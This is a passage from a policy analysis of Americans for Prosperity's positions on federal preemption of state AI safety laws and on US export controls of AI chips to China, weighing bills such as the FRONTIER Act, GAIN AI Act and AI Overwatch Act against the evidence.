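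A pause would also leave Congress with less to learn from. Bullock notes that a federal bill drafted in 2026 took some of its transparency provisions almost verbatim from SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 two months after the Senate rejected the ten-year ban, so if the ban had passed, Congress might well have had no such law to copy.

### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

AFP cites the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a precedent for a moratorium. The Act barred states from taxing internet access or imposing taxes that discriminated against online commerce. AFP told the White House that the Act had protected a new technology from excessive government action, and that "similar solutions" would help AI.

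The comparison works in one respect, since the Act blocked taxes that singled out the internet but left ordinary sales taxes alone, much as AFP now wants to block laws that single out AI but keep ordinary law.

But the Act covered taxes, and states could still regulate how companies behaved online. A state can find other ways to raise the revenue it loses when it can't tax internet access, but it may have no other way to protect people from a harmful practice if it can't make a rule against it. The Act is therefore decent evidence that Congress can shelter a young industry from state taxes, but little evidence about whether suspending safety or consumer rules is wise.

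The history of the Act also makes it harder to believe that preemption would be temporary. Congress first passed the ban for three years, extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. AFP cites that permanence as proof that the approach was valuable, and it may have been. Ten months after AFP made that argument, its coalition assured Congress that time-limited preemption would avoid "locking in a permanent regulatory outcome".

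### State authority

Ottero wrote in October 2025 that a moratorium "would not infringe upon state authority" and would provide "a coordinated baseline". The first claim is hard to defend, because a moratorium stops states from making or enforcing laws that they otherwise could. AFP could have made the stronger claim that the infringement would be lawful, because Congress has the constitutional power to regulate interstate commerce and valid federal law overrides state law.

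In November 2025, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws, according to their national association, NAAG (2025). They cited scams, deepfakes and harmful interactions with children and older people, and argued that states needed to be able to respond as threats changed. The signatories came from both parties and included the attorneys general of Utah, Kansas, Louisiana and Tennessee.

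State legislators sent a similar letter in June 2026. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among its signatories. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours AI safety rules, organised the letter, so the signatories aren't a random sample of legislators. Still, the near-even party split is awkward for the coalition AFP joined in March, which blamed state bills on a "fear-based narrative pushed by activists".

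AFP and its allies reply that preemption would not leave AI unregulated, because existing laws would still apply. This is a good answer for some harms. A criminal who clones a grandson's voice to steal money commits fraud, whatever software he uses. The answer is less convincing where no existing law clearly fits, as when a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself. It fails for disclosure, since no general law requires a developer to publish a safety plan or report losing control of a model. The attorneys general, who enforce many of the existing laws, evidently think they need more, though they have an interest in keeping their own powers.

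The White House framework weakens this reply further because it would stop states from penalising an AI developer for "a third party's unlawful conduct" involving its model. Suppose a company releases a model with no safeguards and someone uses it to defraud thousands of people. The state could prosecute the fraudster if it found him, but it couldn't penalise the company.

The case for this limit is similar to AFP's case for Section 230. But much of the law on compensating injured people is state law, so a broad version would cut back the after-the-fact remedies that AFP wants to rely on. The joint letter on driverless cars that AFP signed years earlier would have left state liability law in place.

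### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It roughly followed the bargain that AFP's coalition had described in January, in which Congress would temporarily preempt some state laws and set a national standard, but the draft's standard would impose substantive duties.

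The draft would require large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to audits. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would assess each developer twice a year. In return, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. The preemption, transparency duties and audit duties would all expire after three years.

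According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the draft would turn the main frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois into national standards, which state attorneys general could help enforce. It would displace California's AB 2013 and part of the state's law on watermarking AI-generated content. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, and injured people could still bring product liability claims.

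On paper, the draft meets most of what AFP's coalition asked for, since its preemption is temporary, covers only AI-specific laws and leaves existing law in force. But it also imposes safety duties before any harm has occurred and gives a federal agency broad power to write rules, whereas the White House framework that AFP endorsed says Congress should create no new body to regulate AI. In its letters, AFP treats uniform rules and light rules as though they came together, but the draft would make the rules uniform without keeping them light.

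It is unclear whether AFP would accept that trade. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) collected reactions from industry, labour and advocacy groups but did not quote AFP. NetChoice, which had signed both 2026 coalition letters, objected that the "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption itself a "non-starter". So AFP would have had allies on the right if it objected to either part of the trade.

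Critics on the safety side mostly objected to how broadly the draft would preempt state law. The state legislators complained that it would override state laws without a federal framework to replace them. Their complaint fairly describes what would happen to AB 2013, but it is wrong about frontier safety, where the federal duties would in some ways be stronger.

Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. The phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption statute, and he expects courts to consider a state law's effects as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. By the same reasoning, a state rule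 about child safety in chatbots might be preempted if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. If he is right, the distinction between development and use, which the White House also relies on, would protect fewer state laws than it seems to.

The sponsors narrowed the preemption in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the act would stop states only from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks from frontier models, and it expressly preserves laws that protect minors. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the preemption has no end date and would start immediately, while the market for auditors would take years to set up.

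| Proposal | State laws it would block | Duration | Federal duties for frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget bill provision, 2025 | State and local regulation of AI | Ten years | None |
| AFP coalition letter, January 2026 | "Certain" laws specific to AI | Temporary, length not given | None specified |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development, and others that impose "undue burdens" | No end date given | None specified |
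| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development | Three years | Safety plans, incident reports, audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting | No end date | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, emergency orders |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. AFP would presumably dislike this power, but it also worries about officials having too much discretion, and the alternative may give them more. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from one of Anthropic's models. According to Bullock, this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public without due process. Under the Act, an emergency order would be the only way for federal officials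 to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could challenge it in court.

The House sent the bill to two committees on July 23, and it had gone no further by September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026), and Axios had expected that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own framework. Preemption with few federal duties, which AFP backed in March, now looks unlikely to pass.

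## How does AFP use competition with China?

AFP argues that regulation at home and broad limits on selling American chips abroad would both slow American developers and end the country's lead over China in AI. The argument against domestic regulation goes back to the bills AFP endorsed in 2020, and AFP also uses it against differing state laws, which it says weaken the country. On exports, AFP disagrees with China hawks, who also want the United States to win but want to sell China fewer chips.

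AFP usually makes the domestic argument briefly. In AFP's October 2025 article *GAIN or Lose act?*, Mario Ottero wrote that America came to lead in technology through "innovation, openness, and competition", not more regulation. How convincing this is depends on the rule. Slow permits for power and data centres could well matter. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes Amazon and Microsoft executives who suggested that electricity was a bigger constraint than chips, while China was investing in enormous energy projects. But the reporting rule that AFP Foundation fought in 2024 would have required little paperwork, and it is hard to see how that could decide a race with China.

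People who share AFP's goal of beating China in AI also use that goal to argue for more control. Republican Senator Tim Scott said that losing the AI race "is not an option" and that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scissors and Wong (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, said in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that Washington can't claim to want to win while "protecting loopholes for China to exploit". The disagreement is about whether selling chips to China helps or hurts the American lead.

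### The GAIN AI Act

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia, the largest maker of such chips, then designed a weaker one, the H20, to stay within the limits. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July in return for a 15 percent fee. Supporters of the GAIN AI Act worried that such sales would make American buyers wait for chips.

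The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), covers sales of advanced data-centre chips to "countries of concern", a group of about two dozen that includes China. The seller would need an export licence and would have to certify that:

- it had publicly offered the chips to American buyers for at least 15 business days and given them preference
- it had no backlog of American orders, and could not reasonably foresee the sale causing one within 12 months
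- it was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms

AFP described a much broader bill. Ottero wrote that chipmakers would have to fill domestic orders "before exporting to other countries". Citing the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, he also wrote that the bill would extend restrictions to more than 140 new countries and to technologies like those in gaming consoles. None of these claims matches the Senate text, which excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres. The Senate text would also waive some existing licence requirements for trusted American companies that send chips to other countries and keep control of them.

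Ottero wrote before senators introduced that text in November, and he may have been describing an earlier version. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* reported that the first draft, part of the annual defence bill, put domestic orders ahead of all overseas ones. However, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and American Compass, a conservative think tank, had already said in a September letter supporting the bill that it placed no restrictions on exports to allies. AFP should at least have mentioned that the bill's supporters read it differently.

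### Do foreign sales pay for research?

AFP's economic argument starts from the cost of designing a chip. Suppose a design costs $10 billion and each chip sells for $10,000 more than it costs to make. The company has to sell a million chips to recover the design cost, and only sales beyond that can help pay for the next design. A large foreign market makes both easier. *Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a security think tank, says that China bought 31.4 percent of the world's semiconductors in 2022 and that American firms had 53.4 percent of that market. American sales to China were therefore about a sixth of all chip sales worldwide, though the GAIN AI Act doesn't cover most types of chip.

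This argument depends on the chipmaker having chips to spare. If it can sell everything it makes to Americans, a ban on sales to China costs it little. The September letter relied on this point. In late 2024, Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell line, were booked out about a year ahead, and in August 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that "Everything's sold out." Even the weaker chips for China need the same scarce memory and packaging. The letter added that without a shortage, Nvidia could easily supply American buyers and still sell to China.

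Respected think tanks have also published arguments against the bill. Brookings argued that Chinese buyers would offer less for chips if an American could take them at the last minute, and that officials could punish a company whose 12-month forecast turned out wrong. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, a CSIS commentary by trade lawyer Thomas Howell, calls the bill protectionism, as AFP did, and warns that the paperwork could delay deliveries to Americans too. These are good objections to the certification, even for someone who wants American customers served first.

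Howell also said the shortage did not exist, citing Nvidia and the White House science adviser. Later reporting supports this claim less well. In December 2026 ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reported that supplies of memory, packaging and manufacturing capacity had struggled to keep up with demand.

Nvidia's experience also complicates AFP's argument. In November 2026 the government barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that this could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). But Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the backlog for newer chips meant overall revenue would not suffer.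 AFP's argument would be stronger if chip supply had caught up with demand.

The shortage also affects who gains from the bill. AFP had opposed AI licensing partly because it would favour large companies over start-ups, but start-ups are among the customers the bill's supporters wanted to move up the queue.

### AFP's figures

AFP says that earlier export controls reduced American firms' market value by $130 billion. Several paragraphs later, it says that the firms' share prices fell by an average of 2.5 percent when their Chinese customers came under restrictions. Both figures express the same result, though a reader could easily take them for separate losses.

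The underlying study, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), is a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report on American suppliers affected by controls on selected Chinese firms. According to the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, the suppliers' shares returned 2.5 percent less than a standard market model would predict over the twenty days after the government imposed controls. The shortfall came to $130 billion across the whole group.

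The study is good evidence that export controls hurt the companies that lose customers. Crosignani and colleagues also found that profitability, employment and bank lending fell, and that suppliers struggled to replace their Chinese buyers. But AFP's argument also requires that lower profits lead to less research, and the evidence for that is thin. CSIS notes that the affected firms' capital spending stayed stable. Capital spending and research differ, but a company that expected a long decline would probably cut both. The controls in the study also stopped sales to the listed firms, whereas the GAIN AI Act would allow a sale if American buyers had been served and the government granted a licence, so it would probably cost companies less.

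AFP's other main figure is a 65.1 percent rise in patenting in technologies related to the restrictions. It comes from *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, in which Liu, Liu and colleagues studied a 2007 US rule on exports to China of civilian products with military applications. They compared goods the rule covered with goods it narrowly excluded. Chinese firms that lost access imported much less of the controlled products, raised research spending by 49.1 percent and filed more patents, including in unrelated fields.

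This is fairly strong support for AFP's general point that controls can push a rival to innovate, but it is a poor guide to how fast China will catch up in AI chips, because a patent isn't a working product and only a few companies in the world can manufacture chips this advanced. By contrast, *Technological Decoupling?* (2024) found that US sanctions reduced both the number and the quality of targeted Chinese firms' patents, mainly because those firms worked less with American inventors. Firms that already had many patents were less affected.

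These findings may be compatible. A firm has a reason to develop its own part when it can no longer buy one, but losing research partners deprives it of some of the knowledge it needs to do so. Chip controls restrict purchases more than research partnerships, which supports AFP's argument, but that doesn't make the 65.1 percent figure a forecast.

### The AI Overwatch Act

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much more capable chip than the H20, with the US government taking 25 percent. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded with the AI Overwatch Act. The bill would cover sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20. Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026) reports that Mast's committee and the Senate Banking Committee would have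 30 days to review a licence and potentially block it. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compares the bill to the way Congress reviews arms sales.

Mast's committee passed the bill in January 2026. Two months later, Ottero criticized it in the Washington Examiner article *Say no to veto* (2026), arguing that a congressional veto would make export decisions slow and unpredictable, and that foreign customers would avoid a supplier that might cut them off. He wrote that Congress could instead oversee the process through hearings and classified briefings. He also returned to the research argument, writing that leading American chipmakers earn about two-thirds of their revenue abroad and that Nvidia spent more than $12 billion on research and development in 2025.

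The point about unpredictability is reasonable, since a company can't easily plan production around a vote in Congress. But the two-thirds figure is misleading, because it includes all sales outside the United States, such as those to Europe and Taiwan, and the bill concerns only adversaries. A better measure is Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips from the family that includes the H200. Those sales were $2.4 billion in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is about a fifth of the annual research budget that Ottero cited, so the money matters, but it is far less than two-thirds of Nvidia's revenue.

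Ottero also wrote that American chips have "a slight performance edge" over Huawei's best. Five months earlier he had conceded that China "cannot currently produce top-tier AI chips". Both could be true if Huawei improved quickly or if "top-tier" is a narrow category, but he gives no measurements in either article. If the performance gap is small, a ban denies China little and isn't worth the lost revenue, but if it is large, selling the chips gives China something it can't make.

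Chinese developers seem to think American chips are enough better than Chinese ones to justify the effort of getting them. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged to senators in December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Some of this demand may reflect a shortage of Chinese chips more than their quality.

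AFP was right that Beijing would discourage foreign chips. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Reuters reported that by November about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. But this also weakens AFP's case for selling. China was limiting purchases while Washington was allowing them, so China's drive for self-sufficiency doesn't depend only on American controls, and looser controls can't guarantee American firms the revenue.

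### What AFP would still restrict, and where policy stands

AFP accepts some export controls. In October 2025 Ottero wanted them "narrow and evidence-based", limited to clear security threats, with consistent trade rules agreed with allies. In March he granted that keeping the latest American technology from adversaries makes sense. He did not name a chip AFP would restrict or explain how officials should recognise a clear threat. This is a serious gap because the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a military system, and the seller may not know which one the buyer plans to train.

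The GAIN AI Act has stalled. Faisal reports that Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied Congress to drop it from the 2025 defence bill. PolicySoup's *S. 3150 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the separate Senate bill as still in committee.

The AI Overwatch Act is much closer to becoming law. On December 3, 2026, Scott gave the last approval leaders needed to attach it to this year's defence bill, which Congress has passed annually for more than half a century. The current version goes well beyond the veto that AFP criticised. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, down from two years in an earlier draft, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Two related bills would require companies to track chips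 abroad and would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. AFP could accept the Blackwell ban under its exception for the latest technology, though it would presumably still object to the veto.

Sales to China had already mostly stopped by then. The Commerce Department began considering H200 licences case by case in January, and the US government approved ten Chinese buyers. But on November 17 Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.
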